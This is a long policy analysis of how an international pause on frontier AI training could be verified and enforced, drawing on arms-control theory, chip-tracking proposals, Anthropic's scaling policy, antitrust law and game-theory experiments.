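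A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence argues for full transparency. Its author works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI companies' models and safety practices. When METR examined the risk of AI companies losing control of their models, it had to decide in advance which facts it needed and justify each question. It could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss all of them. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of any unlocked doors. With full transparency, outsiders could look for dangers they had not thought to ask about. If governments then banned a practice, anyone could see whether a company was still using it.

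The post concedes that Plan A would nearly wipe out some very valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead over China. It says a more limited system of outside auditors is the more likely result.

One critic in the online discussion of *AI 2040* fears that open research would help covert projects. Plan A restricts what people can do with large computing clusters but leaves ideas public, so a researcher could publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The AI Futures Project concedes part of this in the scenario. When a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards AI that keeps learning on the job, *AI 2040* calls the progress "a huge gift" to any covert project.

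The authors reply that Plan A would slow the discovery of better algorithms, because companies that could not keep a discovery secret would profit less from it. Regulators would also favour advances that come from more computing power or are hard to copy. The authors add that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. One author was open to stricter limits if there were political support and a way to reduce that harm. Another participant pointed out that secrecy would not remove the danger, because even if only Washington and Beijing had such an algorithm, each could still run it without the other knowing.

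Another critic likes the transparency but asks who would then decide what to ban. In the 2031 episode, the American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and shout until they agree. The critic argues that governments will not sign a deal that leaves their disputes to be settled by pressure. An author replied that the team had left the structure loose on purpose, that the plan would still improve on the present situation, and that they would welcome a better procedure.

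Both sides are discussing a deal in which China opens its laboratories too. If A published its methods alone, B would get the know-how but A would learn nothing about B. If this cut the time B needed to catch up in secret from 12 months to 6, the detection rate needed to deter B would double, from 0.032 to 0.064 findings a month. At a detection rate of 0.04 findings a month, B would have complied before the disclosure but would do better by cheating after it.

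Sharing know-how makes more sense in exchange for cooperation. *The IAEA Solution*, a model of technology races named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the trailing side gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under a pause, A could offer B help with medical uses of AI or with safety methods that add little to capability, and withdraw the help if B stopped cooperating.

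### What Anthropic's pledge to pause achieved

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It did not require its competitors to do the same, and it dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends measures for the whole industry but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

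According to the policy, this situation "has not yet arisen". None of Anthropic's competitors had yet ignored a pause, so the company was acting on a prediction about them. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Experts gave much the same reason for the July letter from laboratory staff, according to Fortune (2026).

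In announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) says that the old one influenced others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and the same principles helped shape laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice. Anthropic had also hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But it often couldn't tell whether a model had reached that level, so it had a weak case for asking others to stop. Competitors copied the framework, which was fairly easy, but nobody knows whether they would have copied a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended training in July, but they did so after security incidents, and it is unclear whether either was responding to the other.

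The new policy replaces the old pledge with two promises that depend on competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument. It will then match their safety, delaying if necessary. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. With a competitor like B, it might never have enough evidence to trigger either promise, even if B were far behind or very careful.

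Anthropic also lost some trust by dropping the pledge. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises from laboratories worthless. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but a competitor can't rely on that. The original pledge was weak for a similar reason, since Anthropic's board could change it and the main penalty was damage to the company's reputation.

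Anthropic's new policy requires more disclosure. The company will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety. If a report covers a highly capable model and the redactions are significant, outside reviewers will see a nearly complete version and publish their opinion of it. During a pause, A could similarly show its methods to a few trusted reviewers and publish only their findings on whether it had stopped.

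### Why disclosure by B is worth more

A learns nothing more about B by making these disclosures. But if B let A see enough to deter it, the two could replace their race with a joint pause, and each would get 2.5 instead of 1.0. B could therefore give up secrets worth almost 1.5 to it and still gain.

B's disclosure would also be a credible signal that it is keeping to the pause, because B would lose more by disclosing if it were cheating. Releasing records that would expose a secret training run would end a cheating B's breakout, whereas an honest B would give up only whatever else the records reveal.

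B may still have honest reasons to refuse, so a refusal is only weak evidence that it is cheating. Its records might show an enemy which sites to attack, or reveal that B is further behind than its rivals think. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a finding by Kydd that states seen as weak tend to arm in private, because this gets them a better bargain.

Even if B agreed to publish records, they would not be enough to show that it had paused. B could release accurate power readings from every data centre A knew about while training a model in a secret one. A will have little reason to rely on B's disclosures unless someone A trusts can look for what B has left out.

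## Agreeing on inspections both sides can accept

Inspectors could look for anything B has left out of its records. But a search of B's territory thorough enough to rule out a secret training run would also reveal a lot that has nothing to do with the pause, so B may refuse to let inspectors in even if it is complying.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman say they think this problem explains much of the world's arms racing. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state that wants to prove it isn't arming can let the other side inspect it, and they ask why states so seldom do.

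### Enough access, but not too much

In their model, state A monitors and state B may arm, matching the labels used here. In each period, A either offers B a share of what they are disputing or takes a costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest secretly in arms. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed in that period, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B is open.

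B will keep an agreement if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

S is the value the two sides save by avoiding B's arming and A's response to it, and it is the most A can threaten to take away. G is how much better off B would be with its new weapons than it would be if A punished it, and δ discounts the future. The left side is what B stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that its investment is detected. The right side is what B expects to gain by investing, minus the cost. Coe and Vaynman call the need for a high enough τ the transparency requirement.

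They assume that B reveals a successful investment at once, because it wants to use its new strength to bargain. A government with a secret AI system might prefer to keep it hidden, and a pause would then depend more on detection.

If opening up did B no harm, some level of monitoring would always support an agreement, even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. In Gan's terms, a high enough detection rate can make up for a short response window. But inspectors also learn things that would help A in a war or a race. If they learn too much, A does better by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the agreement, and B, foreseeing this, refuses to agree. This upper limit on access is the security requirement. Coe and Vaynman call the tension between the two requirements the transparency-security trade-off. An agreement is possible only if the access needed to deter B is less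 than the access that would tempt A to break it.

The running example shows how the two limits interact, using illustrative numbers that don't come from Coe and Vaynman. The rate of detecting cheating by B has to rise from 0.01 findings a month to 0.0319, where B no longer gains by cheating. A gets 2.5 by complying and only 1.20 by cheating, because B would probably catch it. A would therefore do better to break the pause if inspections gave it secrets worth more than 1.3 to it in a race. If each extra 0.01 in the detection rate reveals secrets worth 0.4 to A, reaching 0.0319 reveals 0.88 in total, which is too little for A to gain by breaking the pause. If each extra 0.01 reveals 0.7, the total is 1.53, and any level of inspection high enough to deter B would give A a reason to break the pause.

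### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing international inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The office that hid the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors couldn't confirm that the programmes had ended without learning how his guards worked. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to his palaces or to sites linked to his security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

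Recordings of Saddam's meetings support this account of his motives. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the two countries would have avoided war if inspections had posed no such threat. That claim is harder to accept because Washington was already trying to remove him.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. They needed no inspectors for the ships, which took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of any new battleship. Aircraft were harder to limit, because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Inspections could have dealt with this, and the Allies thought their inspections in Germany after the First World War had worked. But Britain would not accept them at home. Its stocks of war material had fallen so low that the inspectors' findings would have given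 France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. A state may therefore refuse inspections to hide weakness, as an honest B might.

The best evidence comes from the talks on intermediate-range missiles, because the same two governments negotiated twice over the same weapons. From 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of missile-related sites "anytime anywhere". Moscow refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal, since Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and radar. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed access to a single production site, and the two sides signed a treaty. The proposal included a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type but revealed no technical details of the permitted ones.

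Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power, and Soviet leaders had decided that their military was exaggerating the danger of inspections. Coe and Vaynman count this as part of their explanation, because their theory depends on how severe each side believes the trade-off to be. But because Soviet politics and the inspection design both changed, the case can't show how much of the success was due to the sensor.

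They also point out that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows the cases were important, but not how often the trade-off, rather than ordinary hostility, prevented an agreement.

### Why equal inspections can cost one side more

A treaty could give A and B the same number of visits, with the same notice and powers. Coe and Vaynman explain why one state might still give up far more than the other. In one state, the press reports freely and civilian companies own the sites inspectors would visit, so inspections reveal little that outsiders couldn't already learn. In another, the government controls the press and the army runs the sites, so an inspector might also see how strong its other forces are, how corrupt its officials are, or how loyal its officers are. During the Cold War, the United States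 thought its openness put it at a disadvantage, so it favoured inspections, while the Soviet Union resisted them.

Suppose inspections cost B twice as much as they cost A. Gan's parties stop paying for monitoring at 0.0556 findings a month, which implies a price of 27 per unit of m. A pays that price and B pays 54, a figure chosen for illustration. Suppose also that inspectors alone must reach the threshold rate of 0.0319 in each country, because neither government will let a treaty depend on leaks and news reports.

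| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of a joint pause | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Cost of inspections | 0.86 | 1.72 |
| What remains | 1.64 | 0.78 |
| Value of a joint race | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gain from the agreement | 0.64 | −0.22 |

B would rather race than sign, even though it prefers a joint pause to a joint race and has no plan to cheat. To outsiders, its refusal would look the same as that of a party with something to hide.

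The assumption that B has more to lose might be wrong. If A is ahead, its laboratories' training methods may be the most valuable secrets on either side, and B's inspectors would be close to them. The CIA noted in 1951 that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but also risk more sensitive disclosures by the United States. If A had more to lose, the numbers in the table would swap, and B would have to compensate A.

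### Payments, unequal duties and staged access

Since A gains more than B loses, A can compensate B for signing. Any transfer between 0.22 and 0.64 leaves both better off, and a transfer of 0.43 would give each a gain of about 0.21. A could offer money, trade concessions or access to its AI services. Chips would be a poor choice, because they would help B if it later broke out.

B would want the payment up front, because it can't take its secrets back once inspectors have learned them, and until it was paid it would have only A's word that the money was coming. A would prefer to pay at the end, and only if it hadn't caught B cheating. Late payment would also help deter cheating, because B would have more to lose if caught. With a final payment of 0.43, a detection rate of 0.0258 would be enough to deter B, down from 0.0319. A neutral country could hold the money, if both sides trusted it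 to decide whether B had earned it.

Unequal inspection duties might make payment unnecessary. A is already so visible, at 0.20 findings a month, that inspecting it adds almost nothing to deterrence. If only B admitted inspectors, A would save 0.86 and could pay B much more. If the treaty also counted the 0.01 findings a month that A can already make in B, inspectors there would have to add only 0.0219. That would cost B 1.18 and leave it with a gain of 0.32 before any payment.

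Under its 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers, Iran accepted inspections in return for relief from sanctions, while the United States did not open its own sites. Coe and Vaynman note that the inspectors had comprehensive access to reactors and centrifuge plants but not to military bases, which would have been useful targets in a war. China is in a much stronger position than Iran was, and its state broadcaster has suggested that American companies should submit to audits first, so it is unlikely to accept one-sided inspections. The two sides could still accept different duties of similar weight. For example, B could open its buildings while A gave auditors access to its laboratories' records.

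Staged access would limit what either side could lose if the other backed out. If B opened its sites in ten equal steps and A paid a tenth of the money after each, B would never have exposed more than 0.17 of secrets that A had not yet paid for. But B's detection rate would stay below the threshold until the last step, so the steps should come before the pause rather than during it. Delaying inspectors' reports would also protect secrets, since old information is less useful to an enemy, but it would leave less time to respond. A two-month delay would cut a 12-month response window to ten months and raise the required detection rate from 0.0319 to 0.0383.

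### Whether training can be separated from everything else

The security risk of inspections depends partly on the technology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) draws on work by Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, that suggests two factors matter. The first is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. The second is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, since inspectors checking one use of a widespread technology may learn secrets about many others.

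A missile silo does well on both because it is large, stays in one place and serves a single purpose. A fermenter does badly because it can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, places the data centres that train frontier AI between the two. They are big industrial sites that use a lot of power and depend on a few suppliers. But one cluster may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces, and a monitor who studied its use could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

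To enforce a pause, inspectors must be able to tell forbidden training from permitted work, whoever the user is. In tests, power readings can already distinguish training from other work fairly well. Safety research is harder to separate from forbidden training because some of it also involves training models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a line based on size. The draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. An inspector could check the size of a run without judging its purpose. But the limit would have to fall over time as better algorithms allowed smaller runs to produce more capable models.

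Governments can also limit what else inspectors would see. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues advise states not to put AI facilities next to sensitive military equipment, so that they can admit inspectors later without exposing it. Scher and colleagues propose gathering existing chips into monitored facilities. Either step would let inspectors achieve the same detection rate while seeing less of B's unrelated sensitive equipment, and B could begin moving equipment before any treaty existed.

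### Checking declared sites and finding hidden ones

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work ran as described, that it followed the rules, that declared data centres aren't doing undeclared work, and that there are no undeclared data centres. A sensible cheat will choose whichever part inspectors do worst, so the system is about as good as its weakest part. If inspectors would almost certainly catch B cheating at a declared site but had an 11 per cent chance of catching it at a hidden one, B would use the hidden one.

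All the proposed tools can help to check declared sites, but only some can help to find undeclared ones.

| Tool | Checks declared sites? | Finds undeclared sites? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry | Partly, by showing which chips should be there | Partly, by revealing missing chips | Older and smuggled chips; false records |
| Data-centre inspection | Yes | Only if other evidence points to a site | Exposes other secrets |
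| Network taps and power sensors | Yes | No | Unfinished engineering |
| Security features in chips | Yes | No, but could stop hidden chips from working | Existing chips are insecure |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes | Yes | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| National intelligence | Partly | Yes | Unknown reliability |

A chip registry is the technical measure that comes closest to dealing with hidden sites. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie propose registering AI chips, data centres, chip factories and some of the machines that make chips. Inspectors would visit a random selection to check that everything was at its registered location. For chips already in use, governments would take a census based on manufacturers' records. Aarne and Petrie expect the census to cover nearly all of these chips, because a few large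 companies own most of them. But they admit that a government could pressure its companies to falsify records, which makes it hard to prove that no secret state data centre exists. Smuggled chips pose the same problem, since their owners won't report them.

Scher and colleagues would search for missing chips by combining supply-chain records, power monitoring, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand entry to a suspect site. Of these methods, challenge inspections are the closest to the visits that Saddam obstructed, and B would probably resist them most.

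Aarne and Petrie's main proposal is a small processor attached to each AI chip that produces verifiable records of what the chip has done. It could also require a licence that expires unless the authorities renew it, so that a chip diverted to a secret site would stop working. Neither government would trust a device built by the other, so they suggest fitting one processor from each side and shutting the chip down if their results differ. Inspectors would also test about one in a thousand finished devices, which would give a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices and a near certainty of catching a batch large enough to train a frontier model.

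This would greatly reduce the problem of hidden sites if every chip had such a processor, but millions of existing chips lack one. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could defeat the security features built into current chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these features in 2024. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion.

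Inspectors could add external network taps and power sensors to existing chips. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They say a tap that captured all the traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the surrounding hardware, and that less complete devices would leave a margin of error within which small amounts of training could go undetected. None of these devices can monitor a building that inspectors don't know about.

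Baker and colleagues suggest formal programmes in which employees regularly meet inspectors in person, see some of their employer's claims, and can earn a reward for reporting a violation. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. These methods need no new technology and could begin almost at once. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for an early Gemini model, so a secret project on that scale would have to keep many people quiet. But such a project will need fewer people as AI does more of the research. B would also have to change its laws so that engineers didn't go to prison for speaking to foreign inspectors.

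Researchers have tested confidential safety evaluations as well as the power detector. The UK AI Security Institute ran such evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, using security features in existing chips. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort, even if developers can spread training across many small data centres and algorithms improve quickly, as they assume. But they rely largely on each state's own intelligence for undeclared sites, so their forecast is more reassuring about the sites B declares than about any it hides.

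Five years is also longer than the pause lasts in Gan's main example, where cooperation ends before month 19. So the two sides would have to build most of these tools before the pause began.

Tools that only check declared sites still help against B, the opaque party, because they push it towards a slower breakout on hidden chips. If good chip accounting doubled the window from 12 to 24 months, the rate needed to deter B would fall from 0.0319 to 0.016, and A would need a much smaller improvement in its view of B. This works even if nobody finds the hidden site, as long as inspectors can limit how many chips it could contain.

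### Whether better monitoring makes agreement easier

Daley doubts that better monitoring will necessarily help. B hands over less compliance data because it worries about what A could infer from it. A is then less sure that B is complying, so it turns to better analysis to make up for the missing data. But the same analysis can reveal how often B's laboratories run experiments and how reliable their chips are, especially when A also uses satellite images and hiring records. B also has to allow for what future AI systems might extract from data that A stores today. So B offers even less data while A asks for more, and the better analysis has made agreement harder.

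Politics can make it harder to agree on inspections. Instruments can't settle how much doubt a government should accept. The United States and the Soviet Union ran into this problem in 1963, when they couldn't agree on the number of inspections for a nuclear test ban. Opponents of a pause could treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that a pause can't be verified. Satisfying them would take more intrusive inspections, which would make the other side more afraid of spying.

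In the running example, whether B gains from signing depends on how much it has to reveal for each unit of detection. Suppose new software makes each inspection 50 per cent better at catching cheating but doubles what the inspection reveals about everything else. B's exposure rises from 54 to 72, and its loss from signing grows from 0.22 to 0.80. If a different method caught as much cheating as the original inspections but revealed half as much, B's exposure would fall to 27 and it would gain 0.64 from signing, with no need for payment.

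*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article by Vaynman, argues that better satellites are likely to make agreements easier, because they work without the other side's permission and would be watching anyway. Tools used inside the other country are harder to agree on, because the inspected side has to know what they collect. An engineer can lock a camera's resolution and direction, but a human inspector can look around, and nobody can prove what he remembers. Vaynman thinks AI analysis will tend to make agreements less likely, since governments keep their algorithms secret and the inspected side can't tell what the algorithms will find. An older instrument that both sides understand may therefore be more useful than a better one that only its owner understands.

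Limited-disclosure methods try to answer this objection by releasing the result of a check but keeping the underlying data private. The factory sensor in the missile treaty did this mechanically. Scientists have since worked on ways to confirm that two nuclear warheads are the same without revealing their design. For AI, Harack and colleagues describe a system in which B's data centre produces a short code that commits B to a particular record of its computing without revealing the record. B then sends the encrypted record to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Software there confirms that the record matches the code and runs A's tests on it, and only the results leave the centre.

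Daley accepts the aim but wants B to be able to check for itself what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise that they will ignore what they shouldn't see. He reports that recent work on minimal disclosure has measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it conjecture that monitoring of frontier computing could do the same against a hostile state.

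A cryptographic proof can show what happened on chips that B has declared, but it can't show that an undeclared warehouse contains no chips. Inspectors have to look inside or measure the building's power use and cooling, and B may turn them away to protect a military programme rather than to hide a training run. Limited disclosure is therefore most useful at declared sites, where B is already easiest to check. It would still make an agreement more likely, because B would reveal less at those sites and might then accept a small number of challenge inspections.

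### Auditors and competition law

A trusted third party could reduce the trade-off by inspecting every site and reporting only whether each side had complied. Coe and Vaynman warn that this fails if either side thinks the inspectors are biased or that its rival has planted spies among them, as happened in Iraq. Baker and colleagues add that an international body would lack the intelligence services of a large state. As a compromise, they suggest that a national office hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

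Companies should find it easier than governments to agree on inspections. The secrets at stake are mostly commercial, and a company can sue an auditor who leaks them. An auditor could examine B's computing records and tell A only whether B had stopped, which would mostly make up for B being harder to watch. The auditor would still need to find any computing that B had left out of its records, but a company has fewer ways to hide a data centre than a government does, and its cloud suppliers keep their own records.

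American competition law is a bigger obstacle because, as Felstead warns, a court might see a joint pause as an illegal limit on output. Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, courts usually condemn such limits without weighing their benefits against their harms. Even if a court did weigh them, it might not count safety as a benefit. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

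The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement, but B has no duty to let anyone check and stays as opaque as before. A formal agreement could include inspections and penalties but carries the greatest legal risk. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though a court might still see it as a joint restraint because one company's failed test would stop another's work.

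The intermediate version suits an unequal pair best, because B can show its records to the auditor without showing them to A. Paying B to accept would be riskier between companies than between states, because a court would probably be suspicious of a company that paid a competitor to stop developing products, whatever the reason.

A company's lawyers might advise against a pause even if they expected to win in court. The company would face years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general who can sue regardless of what the federal government decides. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into new guidance on cooperation between competitors, and several submissions ask the agencies to protect safety work. Felstead wants the guidance to say when courts should weigh a pause's benefits instead of condemning it outright.

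The simplest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The law could also compel a company like B to admit auditors, which a voluntary contract can't do. In June, Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a law.

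## Reading silence and suspicious signs during the pause

Suppose A and B have agreed to a pause and both have stopped. Each now has to judge the other mostly by the absence of suspicious signs. If a month passes without a leak, an odd power reading or a missing shipment of chips, A has to decide whether that is evidence that B has stopped.

### What a quiet year is worth

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In terms of odds, it is

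odds of cheating after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the rival is cheating ÷ chance of the evidence if it is honest).

Suppose each side starts with a 30 per cent belief that the other is cheating, which is odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Assume for now that findings are never false, so an honest rival always has a quiet year, meaning one with no findings. B would catch a cheating A within a year 91 per cent of the time, so a cheating A has a 9 per cent chance of a quiet year. After a quiet year, B's odds that A is cheating fall to 0.43 × 0.09 = 0.039, a belief of about 4 per cent. A would catch a cheating B only 11 per cent of the time, so after a quiet year A's odds that B is cheating fall only to 0.43 × 0.89 = 0.38, a belief of about 28 per cent.

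The table shows both beliefs over three years. The middle column is for a rival at the threshold detection rate, where cheating stops being worthwhile.

| Months without a finding | Belief that A is cheating (0.20 findings a month) | Belief about a rival at the threshold (0.0319) | Belief that B is cheating (0.01) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 6 | 11% | 26% | 29% |
| 12 | 4% | 23% | 28% |
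| 24 | 0.4% | 17% | 25% |
| 36 | 0.03% | 12% | 23% |

A year of compliance therefore raises trust in an honest B by about two percentage points. B would need 20 quiet years to earn the trust that A earns in one. So when both sides comply, opacity preserves whatever mistrust they started with.

The middle column shows that monitoring good enough to deter a rival can still give little reassurance. After a quiet year at the threshold, the watching side still puts the chance of cheating at 23 per cent. It might reasonably lower that figure because a calculating rival has nothing to gain by cheating. But this depends on knowing what the rival values, and A knows little about what B values.

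Silence can't justify becoming more suspicious, though, even if an official might say it only shows how well B hides things. If a cheat is even slightly more likely than an honest party to leave traces, a quiet year is evidence in B's favour, but very weak evidence. The table assumes that a cheat started on the first day, so the evidence is weaker still if B could start cheating at any time.

A 28 per cent belief that B is cheating isn't enough for A to end the pause. If A had to choose now between restarting openly and staying paused for good, restarting would lead to a joint race worth 1.0 to A, while staying paused would be worth 2.5 if B is honest and 0.6 if B is cheating. A should restart only if it thinks the chance of cheating is above 79 per cent. The pause is still vulnerable, because A would need little more evidence to pass that threshold. After a quiet year, a sign ten times as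 likely to come from a cheat as from an honest party would be enough. With the same payoffs, B would need a sign nearly a hundred times as likely before it restarted against A.

B can also work out that one piece of bad luck could end the pause, so an honest B might keep a restart plan ready. If A learned of the plan, it would look like preparation for a breakout.

### How many false alarms are too many

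Most of the signs A could see, such as a busy data centre or a researcher's departure, can have innocent explanations. Suppose that if B were cheating, A would have a 45 per cent chance of seeing at least one such sign within a year. How strongly such a sign suggests cheating then depends on how often A would see one if B were honest.

| Chance that an honest B triggers an alarm in a year | Belief that B is cheating after an alarm |
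| --- | --- |
| 1% | 95% |
| 5% | 79% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 20% | 49% |
| 45% | 30% |

If A plans to restart after a single alarm, it can tolerate about one false alarm every twenty years. At about one every five years, an alarm leaves A roughly undecided, and if the chance of a false alarm is 45 per cent a year, an alarm carries no information.

A false-alarm rate of five per cent a year is hard to meet for a whole country. If A watched 40 large sites in B, and each had a 0.5 per cent chance of looking suspicious in a given year, an honest B would have about an 18 per cent chance of triggering an alarm that year. Watching more sites raises that chance unless the test at each one gets stricter.

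A could wait for a second sign. If two signs each have a 45 per cent chance of appearing when B cheats and a 10 per cent chance when it doesn't, seeing both raises A's belief that B is cheating from 30 to 90 per cent. This holds only if the signs are independent. An analyst's report and a newspaper story based on the same satellite photograph are one sign, and officials who count them as two will be far too confident.

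### Why A sometimes has to respond to an innocent sign

Waiting for two signs would also give B a reason to cheat. A cheating B would produce both within the year only 20 per cent of the time, below the 32 per cent needed to deter it. B would then get 2.75 on average by cheating, more than the 2.5 it gets by complying.

Economists have studied the same difficulty in cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to hold back output to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price falls if somebody overproduces but also if demand is weak. So the firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all go back to competing for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

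A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a price war more likely. If the firms set the trigger and the length of the wars correctly, the risk offsets the gain and nobody cheats. Price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms fight them even though they all know that no one has cheated, because if they let the low price pass, overproducing would carry no risk and each of them would start doing it. A firm also can't gain by sitting out the war, since the others are already competing.

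In Green and Porter's example with weekly prices, the trigger has a 2.5 per cent chance of going off each week and a price war lasts ten weeks. The firms therefore have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of their time punishing an offence that nobody committed. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the cartel that ran American rail freight in the 1880s.

When monitoring is poor, A has to restart after some ambiguous signs, even though some of those restarts will be mistakes. If B knows that A will excuse every ambiguous sign, the risk of producing one won't deter B from cheating. But mistaken restarts cause unnecessary races and also weaken B's reason to be honest, since an honest B will sometimes end up in a race anyway if A restarts after any alarm. With the payoffs used here, A's chance of catching a cheat has to be at least 0.32 + 0.68f, where f is the chance that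 an honest B triggers a restart. If f is 10 per cent, the minimum rises from 32 to 39 per cent.

The cartel's remedy carries over badly to an AI pause in two respects. Firms can end a price war and return to where they were, but ten weeks of racing would leave both sides with more capable models and perhaps less willingness to stop again. Firms also all see the same price, whereas A may see a sign that B knows nothing about. If A restarted because of it, an honest B would think A had broken the pause unprovoked.

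Green and Porter also mention Porter's result that a cartel does best if it gives up some profit in normal times, because firms that are less tempted to cheat need fewer and shorter price wars to deter them. Permitting a little slow progress might help a pause in the same way, by giving each side less to gain from breaking out, but it would make the line between permitted and forbidden training harder to police.

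### What people do in the laboratory

Governments have never run an AI pause, so the nearest evidence on how people handle unreliable signs comes from students playing a game for small sums. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people at Harvard play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, a pair had a seven in eight chance of playing another. In the main version, the computer had a one in eight chance of reversing each intended move. Players knew when it had reversed their own move but saw only the final result of their partner's, so they couldn't tell a betrayal from an accident.

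The benefit of cooperating varied between groups. Players cooperated in 49 to 61 per cent of rounds in the three groups where cooperation could be an equilibrium, and in 32 per cent where constant defection was the only equilibrium. After a partner's first defection, players in those three groups kept cooperating 63 to 67 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent in a version with no errors. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the defection was an error. Once players began punishing, they returned to cooperation in only 18 to 33 per cent of the rounds where Fudenberg and colleagues looked for forgiveness, so they forgave more slowly than the paper's title suggests.

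A little noise did not reduce cooperation. Players cooperated in 82 per cent of rounds when one move in sixteen was an error, about the same as the 78 per cent with no errors. When one move in eight was an error, they cooperated in only 59 per cent. The main finding seems solid. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, which succeeded.

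Giving the benefit of the doubt also invites abuse. Some players said they cooperated at the start and then defected, hoping their partner would blame the computer. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that a player who punishes only after two defections in a row loses out to one who alternates between defecting and cooperating. A cheating B might space out its violations so that each one looks like an accident.

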